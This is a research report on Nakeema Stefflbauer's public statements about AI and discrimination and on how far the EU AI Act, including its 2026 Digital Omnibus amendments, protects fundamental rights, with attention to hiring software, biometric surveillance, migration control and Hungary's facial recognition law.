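# Nakeema Stefflbauer and the protection of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

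## Who is Nakeema Stefflbauer, and how does the EU AI Act work?

Nakeema Stefflbauer is a Berlin-based software executive who founded FrauenLoop, a non-profit that teaches women to program. She also writes and speaks about the effects of AI on marginalised groups. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. This report examines what Stefflbauer has said in public about AI and its regulation, and how well the Act protects fundamental rights, given the objections European campaigners have raised against it.

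A limited search found no record of Stefflbauer's own view of the Act. The statements and appearances it found date from 2019 and 2020, before the European Commission proposed the law. The detailed objections to the Act come from civil society coalitions, groups of non-governmental organisations that campaign with shared demands, and it would be a mistake to interpret her earlier statements as support for those demands.

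### Stefflbauer's career

Stefflbauer works in software delivery, getting digital systems built and into use inside organisations. She has led such projects for public and private clients in the United States and Germany, in fields including online learning, e-commerce, and financial and insurance technology, according to the Gunda Werner Institute's biography *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer*. She holds a doctorate from Harvard and an MBA. *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, an undated profile from the Berlin digital conference re:publica, lists her as division director at ERGO Technology & Services, though she may have moved on since.

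Nakeema Stefflbauer is the founder and CEO of FrauenLoop, which trains resident, immigrant and refugee women in technical subjects. In an interview with Projekt Zukunft, a Berlin state programme (*Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer, founder and CEO of FrauenLoop*), she said it reinvents how women learn these subjects by having them work with women who already hold programming jobs, with the aim of finding paid work in the industry. She also founded Techincolor.eu, a network of racially diverse technology leaders in Europe, and invests in early-stage companies as an angel investor. According to Gray Area's *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer*, she advises start-ups on building ethical and sustainable products.

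### Four levels of risk

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, so duties depend on what a system is for and how much harm legislators thought that use could do.

Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI outright, such as building a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. The list had eight entries when it first applied and now has ten, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Several entries have exceptions, some of them for the police. Fines for a prohibited practice can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 15 million euros or 3% for most other breaches, according to EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

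Software that sorts job applications is a high-risk system, so companies may sell and use it only if they meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that falls under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside safety check. Or it may belong to one of the sensitive areas in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of these areas. Arguments about discrimination mostly concern Annex III.

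A provider may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. To do so, the provider must document its assessment and register the system. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

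A customer service chatbot is usually subject only to transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, mentions deepfakes as another case where these duties apply. The risk levels can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet both the transparency duties and the full high-risk requirements.

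The remaining category covers most AI. The Act adds no duties specific to a spam filter, for example, but the company that makes it and the office that runs it must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI ("AI literacy" in the Act). That duty is general and, since this summer, light.

### Who owes what

The high-risk rules divide duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. The firm that sells the job application software is the provider, and the employer that screens candidates with it is the deployer. An employer that built its own tool would be both. The candidate is an "affected person", who has rights under the Act but no duties.

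Most of the obligations fall on the provider, and most of these apply before the first sale. Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design where feasible, and test the system against measures set beforehand. Its training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and it must check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also write technical documentation and then complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements, before signing a declaration, attaching the CE marking and registering the system. EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* includes these steps. After the sale, the provider must keep the logs it controls, monitor the system's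 performance and correct any problems.

Deployers have a shorter list of duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out in full. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. They must keep logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance. Before using a high-risk system on workers, employers must inform them and their representatives. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used, though separate rules apply to law enforcement.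 Public authorities may not use a system that they find missing from the EU database.

Before first using the system, some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a review of how the system could affect people's rights. According to a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the duty covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool.

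### A product safety law with rights added

Conformity assessment, CE marking and market surveillance are standard parts of EU product safety law, which also covers toys and machinery. The maker checks the product against common requirements, marks it, and may then sell it across the single market, while authorities look for bad products afterwards. Article 1 of the Act lists both improving the internal market and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights as purposes.

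Two features of the model matter a good deal for rights. First, providers can often assess their own products. Among the systems in Annex III, independent testing bodies have a role only for biometric ones, as the preamble to the latest amendments confirms, so the provider of hiring software checks its own product. Second, the model relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standardisation organisations. A provider that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Such standards work well for the strength of a cable, but it is less obvious how one would set an acceptable level of discrimination. Article 9 still requires providers to reduce the remaining risk, including the risk to fundamental rights, until it "is judged to be acceptable".

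The provider's risk management covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. A careless or prejudiced user can still do harm with a fair tool, and the Act departs furthest from ordinary product law in dealing with this problem. It bans certain practices because of what they do to people, whatever the quality of the product. Some deployers must assess their own use of a system through a fundamental rights impact assessment. The definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as death and injury.

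Affected people can also complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of certain individual decisions that rest on an Annex III system. National bodies that enforce equality and other rights can access the documentation that the Act requires companies to keep. One of the main disputes between the Act's defenders and the coalitions is how much these provisions help someone whom an algorithm has wronged.

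### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, according to the legal study *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025). The Council, where national governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology in European Sources Online. Negotiators reached a political deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

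The Act's duties become binding in stages after its entry into force. The first bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other applications, followed that August. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 but did not take effect on that date.

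### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its AI strand became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the preamble, the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready on time, and compliance was proving more burdensome than legislators had expected. Lawmakers therefore postponed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

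The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and adds the two 2030 deadlines from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the amended law.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, the bans, the literacy duty and the general-purpose model rules |
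| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; deadline for older content generators to mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III areas, such as employment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems |

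In December 2026, the Act's bans and transparency duties apply, but its high-risk regime does not. Even the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A company that sells hiring software today has none of the high-risk duties, although data protection and equality law still apply to it and its customers. The right to an explanation seems to have little effect in the meantime, because it covers only high-risk systems.

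The Act's newest rules, which have applied since 2 December, prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). This ban is the only part of the Omnibus that plainly adds protection. A provider breaks it if such output is the system's purpose, or if the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to generate such material. The preamble describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, "in particular" against women.

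The other changes to duties are smaller and mixed. The core lists of what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do are unchanged. The literacy duty now requires measures to "support the development" of staff knowledge, where it used to require measures to ensure, as far as possible, a "sufficient level" of it. Deployers that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment may reuse parts of the assessment they have already made under data protection law, and the Commission's AI Office will draw up a questionnaire to simplify the process. Providers that use the exit from the high-risk category must still register, but with less information. Equality bodies and similar authorities now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company where necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the company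 directly.

One amendment directly concerns discrimination. A company may need data on ethnicity or religion to find out whether its system treats ethnic or religious groups differently, but EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. EU lawmakers have extended this permission to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk, under the same safeguards. Companies may use the data only if no other data would suffice, must not give anyone else access, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The text explicitly states that the newly covered companies have no obligation to look for bias.

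If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules' start date, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model went on the market. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays the same could therefore be sold to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems, which include its shared databases for borders, visas and asylum, must comply by the end of that year.

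## What has Stefflbauer said in public about AI, discrimination and regulation?

Stefflbauer's public record on AI runs from 2019 to at least 2023, so some of it came after the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Her own words come from an essay and a few interviews, in which she is most specific about hiring software. The rest is event programmes, announcements and speaker biographies, which show where she appeared and on what subject, but not what she argued.

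The earliest example is a talk Stefflbauer gave at the re:publica conference in 2019. The conference's speaker page has only a biography, which presents her as an advocate of equal access to technology. Humanity in Action's 2020 biography of her says the talk was about automated decision-making and discrimination. Automated decision-making means using software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Humanity in Action says she also spoke on this subject at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens.

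### The essay against "purely data-driven" AI

On 21 July 2019 Stefflbauer published an essay, *How Artificial Intelligence Hype Keeps Us Stuck in "The Good Old Days"*, on the technology site HackerNoon under the name docstefflbauer. The Gunda Werner Institute also published it, on 25 October according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page.

The essay compares the marketing of AI with paranormal romance, a genre of novels in which the love interest is a vampire or other supernatural being. According to HackerNoon's summary, publishers sold these books as an escape from ordinary men and their bad jokes and bad breath, and the technology industry sells "purely data-driven" AI as an escape from ordinary human error. The industry has much more money at stake than the publishers did, because billion-dollar stock market listings depend on the fantasy. HackerNoon credits the summary to a "TL;DR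 App", so the phrasing may not be Stefflbauer's.

Stefflbauer objected to the claim that AI makes no mistakes. Few engineers would make that claim, but it persists in public debate. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2026) examines the stories that have shaped this debate since the release of ChatGPT, and "neutrality and objectivity" is still among them.

The comparison with vampire novels can show that a claim makes good marketing, and the money involved is a reason to distrust it, but neither proves the claim false. Testing the claim requires looking at actual systems, and some of them support Stefflbauer's view.

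An Austrian labour market model was meant to sort jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and the group would determine each person's support. Analyses soon found that it systematically gave lower ratings to older applicants, women with caring responsibilities and people whose first language was not German, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality*.

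This case suggests that more accurate data would not solve the problem. The model may well have been right that employers hired these people less often. If so, it was data-driven and still turned employers' past behaviour into a reason to treat jobseekers differently. People also chose what the model should predict and what should follow from a low score, and no dataset could have settled those choices.

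Amazon's experimental recruitment system, a better-known example, reportedly filtered out women's CVs during testing, and attempts to correct this do not seem to have worked, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Project "FINDHR"*. Amazon said it ended the project before putting the software into use.

The essay's argument is weaker as a comparison between software and people, because human recruiters discriminate too. Elks (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence help close gender gaps at work?*, reported on start-ups that say their systems can interrupt bias in hiring and promotion, and on experts who warned that algorithms are "no silver bullet". The start-ups have an obvious interest in making their claim, but it has some merit. An auditor can run the same CV through a program a thousand times and change only the name, which is hard to do with a recruiter. The Amazon case also supports the start-ups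 slightly, since the reported bias came to light in testing.

Stefflbauer's argument shows that being data-driven does not make software free of human prejudice. It does not show that software discriminates more than the recruiters it replaces, since that depends on both the software and the recruiters.

### The European Parliament hearing

On 12 December 2019 the Greens/EFA group held a three-hour hearing in the European Parliament on bias in automated decisions. The programme, Greens/EFA's *Automated Discrimination?* (2019), lists Stefflbauer as one of five speakers on the first panel. The others were a specialist in digital welfare and human rights, two computing academics and a journalist. The panel's subject was how bias gets into algorithmic systems and what goes wrong when public authorities and private bodies use them.

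The respondent was Gabriele Mazzini, then a policy officer in the European Commission's artificial intelligence unit. He later helped draft the AI Act and then criticised it.

The programme shows that the organisers expected Stefflbauer and Mazzini to be at the same panel, but it doesn't establish that she influenced the Act. The panel had 75 minutes for five speakers, a respondent and any discussion. The Commission proposed the law sixteen months later, after a white paper and a public consultation, and many other people had Mazzini's attention in that time.

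Stefflbauer was also not on the second panel, which discussed which laws needed updating and what new rules were necessary. Its speakers were the machine learning engineer Katharine Jarmul, the technology policy expert Frederike Kaltheuner, and Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights group Access Now, who sat on the EU's expert group on AI. Mazzini responded to them as well. Judging by the programme, any detailed legal proposals he heard at the hearing more likely came from these three than from Stefflbauer.

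A later biography, the Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Nakeema Damali Stefflbauer*, calls her contribution a keynote, though the programme has no keynotes. The hearing was broadcast live, according to a notice in The Correspondent by the journalist on her panel. As examples of the problem, the journalist gave facial recognition that fails on Black faces and hiring algorithms that ignore women. A recording, if one survives, would show what Stefflbauer told Mazzini and how he replied.

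### "Future Tense: AI From the Margins"

Stefflbauer's next documented appearance was on 27 March 2020, when she and Nushin Yazdani, an artist who works on digital justice, presented "Future Tense: AI From the Margins" on the online stage of HAU, a Berlin theatre. According to the Silbersalz Festival, a video talk of the same name by the two women was on exhibit at the Detroit Science Academy in autumn 2021.

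The theatre's announcement, HAU's *Future Tense* (2020), invites the audience to imagine living in a world "designed without you" and dodging tools that "exclude, victimize, or mis-classify you". It also claims that the "norms" AI is creating "perpetuate a grossly unfair system". The announcement is unsigned publicity and gives no examples, so although it reliably shows the event's theme, it is poor evidence of how AI affects people.

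The announcement's theme goes beyond the essay's, from a false claim that companies make about their products to the people those products affect. It also groups together harms that need different remedies. If a facial recognition system confuses two Black women, more representative training data may help. But the same improvement would make the system better at tracking either woman through a city, which she may mind more. The announcement does not indicate which uses of AI, if any, the two speakers would want banned.

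### Hiring software

Stefflbauer's most concrete claims appear in an interview with Umberto Bacchi of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, published in June 2021. It ran in newspapers (Bacchi, *Women get help to outsmart AI*) and on the World Economic Forum's website as *This German non-profit is helping women break into the tech industry* (2021). The interview does not mention the draft AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two months earlier and which classed software that filters job applications as high-risk.

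Stefflbauer told Bacchi that well-qualified women may be rejected before a human has seen their applications. She said applicants need enough of the right keywords in their CVs and should avoid possible trigger words such as "married". Someone who does not know this might "simply be applying and applying and not understanding why you're not getting interviews". The problem could be worse in Germany, where CVs usually include age, nationality and marital status.

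She also described how a hiring system might come to reject mothers. If none of the people a company had successfully hired for a technical role had ever taken maternity leave, an algorithm could treat such leave as disqualifying. She did not name a system that had done this.

Later evidence supports much of this, though the cause is not always the one she gave. Most companies in one survey screen out CVs with gaps of more than six months, according to ellexx's *When algorithms recruit and discriminate*, and a long maternity leave creates such a gap. The employer sets the cut-off and the software applies it, so the system doesn't need to be trained on past hires.

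The law may treat these two cases differently, even though the result for the applicant is the same. The preamble to the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, so a simple filter for gaps could fall outside the Act, while a system that learned the same preference from old hiring data would fall within it. Equality law could still apply to both.

Her advice about keywords also has some support. AlgorithmWatch's *Discrimination by AI in algorithmic hiring* reports that how easily the software could read a CV was decisive for the applicant's score. This concerns legibility rather than vocabulary, but it is just as hard for an applicant to guess. AlgorithmWatch also found that people affected by algorithmic discrimination struggle to recognise it, and recommends more transparency from employers and better training for jobseekers.

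The example in the interview is less conclusive. Gelavizh Ahmadi, a Kurdish Iranian with German citizenship and a doctorate in physics, was repeatedly rejected for computing jobs. She got more responses after she removed her Iranian nationality from her CV. That looks like discrimination, but a biased recruiter or a biased program could explain it equally well, and Ahmadi did not claim to know which was responsible. Chance could also have played a part, since there was only one applicant and no controlled comparison.

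### Who builds the software

Stefflbauer says bias in technology arises because women and people from ethnic minorities rarely take part in developing it. She told Bacchi that without an active role in testing, creating and rolling out software, "we're either going to be ignored or we may even be harmed by ...".

The first half of this is easy to support. The article cites a 2019 survey of 1,200 European technology founders by the investment firm Atomico, in which 84% identified as white and less than 1% as Black, African or Caribbean. It is harder to show that the make-up of the industry causes the bias. A more diverse team building the Austrian model would have had the same labour market data, but it might have asked sooner what a low score would mean for a mother looking for work, or whether the service should score people at all. This is probably the best argument for Stefflbauer's view.

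FrauenLoop addresses both problems Stefflbauer identifies. Graduates who join companies could influence how those companies build software, and in the meantime FrauenLoop helps them with their CVs. The CV advice is useful to the women who get it, but it does not change the filter, so it does not help applicants who have never heard that the word "married" might count against them.

Stefflbauer said that about 40% of graduates had found work by mid-2021. *Meet The Woman Making German Tech More Inclusive* (Kpakima, 2023) reports that by 2023 some 10 to 15 women a year were receiving full-time offers, out of about 50 who completed the twelve-month course. The two figures may not be comparable, since the first could include part-time work and jobs that graduates found later.

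The Heinrich Böll Foundation also published Stefflbauer's write-up of a FrauenLoop study on what keeps resident, migrant and refugee women out of the IT industry. Her undated profile in the speaker directory Speakerinnen lists eight topics for talks, including hiring bias, avoiding bias in product design and "outsmarting discriminating algorithms", but none about legislation.

### After the Act's proposal

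In September 2022, while the Council and Parliament were working on the AI Act, Stefflbauer was the guest on a podcast that accompanies a student-run journal of AI ethics. AIhub's *GRACE Podcast* (2022) has the recording and a biography, but no transcript or summary.

The other is Kpakima's February 2023 profile, in which Stefflbauer talks about the German technology industry rather than AI systems. She asks what companies can be innovating "when everybody looks and talks the same". She is scathing about an earlier effort whose leaders, she says, did not care about the gender imbalance as long as refugees stood at the front of their photographs.

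The profile also quotes Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that campaigned for stronger protections in the Act. Chander praises Stefflbauer's training programme, FrauenLoop, as one of the few inclusion programmes that centre "racialized and marginalized women". Stefflbauer does not comment in the profile on EDRi's demands.

Her own view of the Act, including its treatment of biometrics, migration, enforcement and redress, is undocumented. If she has given one, it is most likely on the podcast, her personal website, the Techincolor.eu site or the FrauenLoop blog.

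## How far does the Act restrict biometric surveillance and AI in migration control?

The AI Act limits facial recognition most strictly when police use it live in a public place. The rules are looser when police search old recordings, and several are weaker at borders. These uses are all forms of remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, usually without their involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face is different because the phone only checks a claimed identity.

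### Live identification by police

Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they can show it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes, according to the European Union's *Article 5* (2024). The first is finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack. The third is finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. So police could not use live facial recognition to look for a pickpocket or someone who has overstayed a visa.

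These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law permitting them. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although registration can come later in an emergency. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use. In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data, according to the copy of the Act's preamble published by DATUREX GmbH, a data protection consultancy. No one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on a match alone.

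The exceptions limit whom the police may look for, but to find one suspect in a railway station, the system still has to scan every passing face and compare it with the suspect's. This is the best argument for a complete ban, because no authorisation procedure can exempt the other passengers from the scan.

The prohibition covers only law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers needs no authorisation under the Act (*Recital 38*), though data protection law restricts such scanning. Officers also need no prior authorisation under the Act to identify someone they have stopped who cannot or will not prove their identity (*Recital 33*). In practice, this rule matters most to people without papers.

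### Searching recorded footage

The Act treats a biometric search that police run on earlier recordings, such as CCTV footage, as "post" identification, a distinction set out in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024). The Act classes systems used for these searches as high-risk but does not ban them.

Under Article 26, police who use a post-remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition on recorded footage, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it to first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. An officer with a clear image of a shoplifter could therefore run it through a database without authorisation. The article does not limit use of these systems to a list of serious crimes or to offences with a minimum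 sentence. It does prohibit untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

Article 26 is part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, data protection law and national law govern searches of recordings.

Which of the two sets of rules applies depends on how soon the identification happens. Identification is "real-time" if it happens without "significant delay", and the definition includes short delays so that police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Act does not say how long a "significant" delay is. A protester may see little difference, since police can use either method to find out who attended.

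### Borders and national security

The preamble says that publicly accessible spaces "should not include prisons or border control". Live facial recognition at a passport checkpoint is therefore outside the ban, though the ban may still apply elsewhere in the same airport.

Many migration systems will instead be high-risk. The list covers lie detectors, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, tools that help officials decide asylum and visa applications, and systems that identify people at borders. Authorities that use them get several concessions:

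- **Registration:** Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read.
- **Checks by two people:** Normally two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.
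- **EU databases:** The end-of-2030 deadline for existing large-scale systems covers Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' biometric data, and ETIAS, which screens visa-exempt travellers.
- **National security:** The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them.

These concessions are central to EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, the statement that the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition issued after Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. The coalition argues that the Act creates a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and security authorities. It began in February 2023 to campaign for migrants and racialised people, and its members include Access Now, Amnesty International and the migrants' rights network PICUM.

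That description is largely fair, but the statement overstates two points. It says the high-risk list leaves out biometric identification systems, but the final list includes them under both biometrics and migration. The list leaves out a narrower set of systems, such as those that check travel documents or forecast migration. The statement also describes the registration rule as an exemption, but authorities do have to register. The coalition is right, however, that under the rule a refugee or a journalist cannot look up which systems a border force uses.

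### Emotion recognition at work and at a border

Suppose a company sells software that judges from a person's face and voice whether they are nervous or lying.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend this prohibition to job applicants, so it should also cover interviews.

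A border authority may use the same software on a traveller if other EU or national law permits it. Since August 2026 it has had to tell her that the system is operating, unless the law allows its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime. From December 2027 the software will count as high-risk, so the authority will have to assign trained people to oversee it and assess its impact on fundamental rights. For an older, unchanged product, the authority has until August 2030 to meet those duties. It may not use the software on its own border guards, because the Act bans such use in the workplace.

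The Act's reasons for the workplace ban make this difference hard to defend. The preamble notes that expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and that workers and students have less power than those who would test them. Both points apply at least as strongly to an asylum seeker facing a border official. The security risks that a government could cite at borders but not in offices are a reason to want a lie detector that works, and according to the preamble, the science is in doubt.

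### What the coalitions asked for

In November 2021 EDRi and more than a hundred other organisations asked for much broader bans than the Commission had proposed that April. They wanted to prohibit remote biometric identification in public spaces, emotion recognition and the profiling of migrants. #ProtectNotSurveil later campaigned for the demands concerning migration.

Parliament took up part of this programme. In June 2023 it backed a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing and border management. National governments wanted exceptions for the police. By November Parliament was considering allowing some live identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in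 a trade-off for prohibitions*.

The table compares the main demands, including those in the March 2024 statement, with the Commission's proposal and the final Act.

| Demand | 2021 proposal | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live identification in public | Ban for police, with exceptions | Same ban, narrower exceptions | Partly met |
| Ban identification from recordings | High-risk | High-risk, with authorisation for some police searches | Mostly rejected |
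| Ban sorting people by sensitive bodily traits | Duty to inform people | Ban on inferring race, sexual orientation and similar traits, with exceptions | Largely met |
| Ban emotion recognition | No ban | Ban at work and in education | Partly met |
| Ban risk profiling of migrants | High-risk | High-risk | Rejected |
| Ban forecasts used for pushbacks (forcing people back over a border) | No specific rule | No specific rule | Rejected |
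| Cover AI in EU migration databases | Existing systems largely exempt | Must comply by end of 2030 | Partly met |
| Register police and migration AI publicly | Public, with less detail | Non-public | Lost ground |
| No blanket national security exemption | Military exemption only | National security exempt too | Lost ground |
| Ban exports of prohibited systems | No rule | No rule | Rejected |

The campaigners did better on biometrics than on migration. The original exception for suspects covered 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final exception covers half as many and sets a higher sentence threshold. But the Act is weaker on secrecy and national security than the Commission's first draft.

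### The case for the exceptions

The Act's preamble, as reproduced on Springlex, defends live identification on the ground that a substantial public interest outweighs the risks in a few situations. The strongest example is the search for a kidnapped child. If police have her photograph and believe she is about to pass through a station, a complete ban would stop them from using the quickest way to find her.

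Police who have cameras, software and a database for finding kidnapped children can use them for other searches as soon as a parliament changes the rules. The Act's safeguards, especially independent authorisation, are meant to prevent this, so much depends on whether anyone enforces them.

When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, the Council justified the changes for police by citing the need to keep sensitive operational data confidential. That is a good reason to hide where a camera is or whom officers are looking for, but a weaker one for hiding that an authority uses a certain type of risk assessment. Access for supervisors helps, but an applicant who does not know that a system exists is unlikely to ask supervisors to examine it.

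The national security exemption rests on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The coalition feared that governments would label any policing or migration control they liked as national security. The word "exclusively" in the exemption makes that harder, because a system that also serves ordinary policing is not exempt. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* (2025) credits the Commission's guidelines with closing this "dangerous loophole", though it still calls for an end to blanket exemptions. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the exemption differently.

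### Hungary's facial recognition law

Hungary provided the first serious test of the ban. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, prohibited assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender transition to minors. The president's office said the purpose was to protect children. Taking part became a petty offence punishable by a fine of up to 500 euros.

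From 15 April 2025, the same amendments let police use automatic face matching for every petty offence. Hungary had permitted facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015 and extended it in 2024 to petty offences punishable by detention. This expansion over ten years, from criminal investigations to offences such as jaywalking, supports the worry that such equipment will be used more widely over time.

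Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) describes how the facial matching works. Police send a facial image, possibly from CCTV or their own footage of a demonstration. The system converts it into a biometric template, compares it with a national register and returns the five closest matches, from which police may select a suspect. They need no prior permission from a judge and can open proceedings on the spot against any number of people.

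EDRi says this amounts to real-time identification that does not meet the Act's criteria. If it is real-time, it clearly breaches the Act, because attending a banned march is not among the listed crimes and does not carry a four-year sentence, and there is no independent authorisation. AlgorithmWatch points out that prosecuting misdemeanours is not one of the exceptions.

Whether the system is real-time is less certain. A Commission spokesperson said the law's legality would depend on whether police used real-time or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. If officers upload images during a march and get names within minutes, EDRi's reading seems right. If they search the film a week later, the ban probably does not apply, and the Act's rules for recordings were not yet in force. The Hungarian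 Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities for details including the system's processing speed, but they refused to disclose it. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) described the law as a direct breach of the Act in *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), but its later *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* says the law "likely violates" the Act.

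Police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but the city held it as a municipal event and several hundred thousand people came. The authorities announced they would not pursue participants. In October an estimated 10,000 people marched at Pécs Pride despite a ban, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). ECNL reports that people saw facial recognition vans at both events. These reports suggest the police were equipped to identify marchers, but do not establish that they identified any.

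Nearly 50 organisations had urged the Commission to act before the Budapest march. A spokesperson said in March that the Commission would not hesitate to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. A year after the amendments, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged".

The march ban lost its force for other reasons. On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law breached EU law, and prosecutors then dropped charges against the mayor of Budapest and the organiser of Pécs Pride, as Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*. The court did not decide whether the face matching was lawful. Péter Magyar's government took office in May, and police did not ban that year's Budapest Pride. On 13 October parliament repealed the anti-LGBTQ provisions of the 2021 law by 139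 votes to 51, according to Bayer (2026) in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*.

The facial recognition rule was still in force after the change of government, on 18 June 2026, when rights groups asked parliament to restore the earlier limits (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok*, 2026). Hegyi's *A tiltakozás alapjog!* (2026), a paper for the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, goes further and proposes that police use facial recognition at assemblies only to identify people who commit violence. It is unclear whether parliament has since changed the rule. If it has not, police can still use facial recognition on a peaceful protester who steps into the road.

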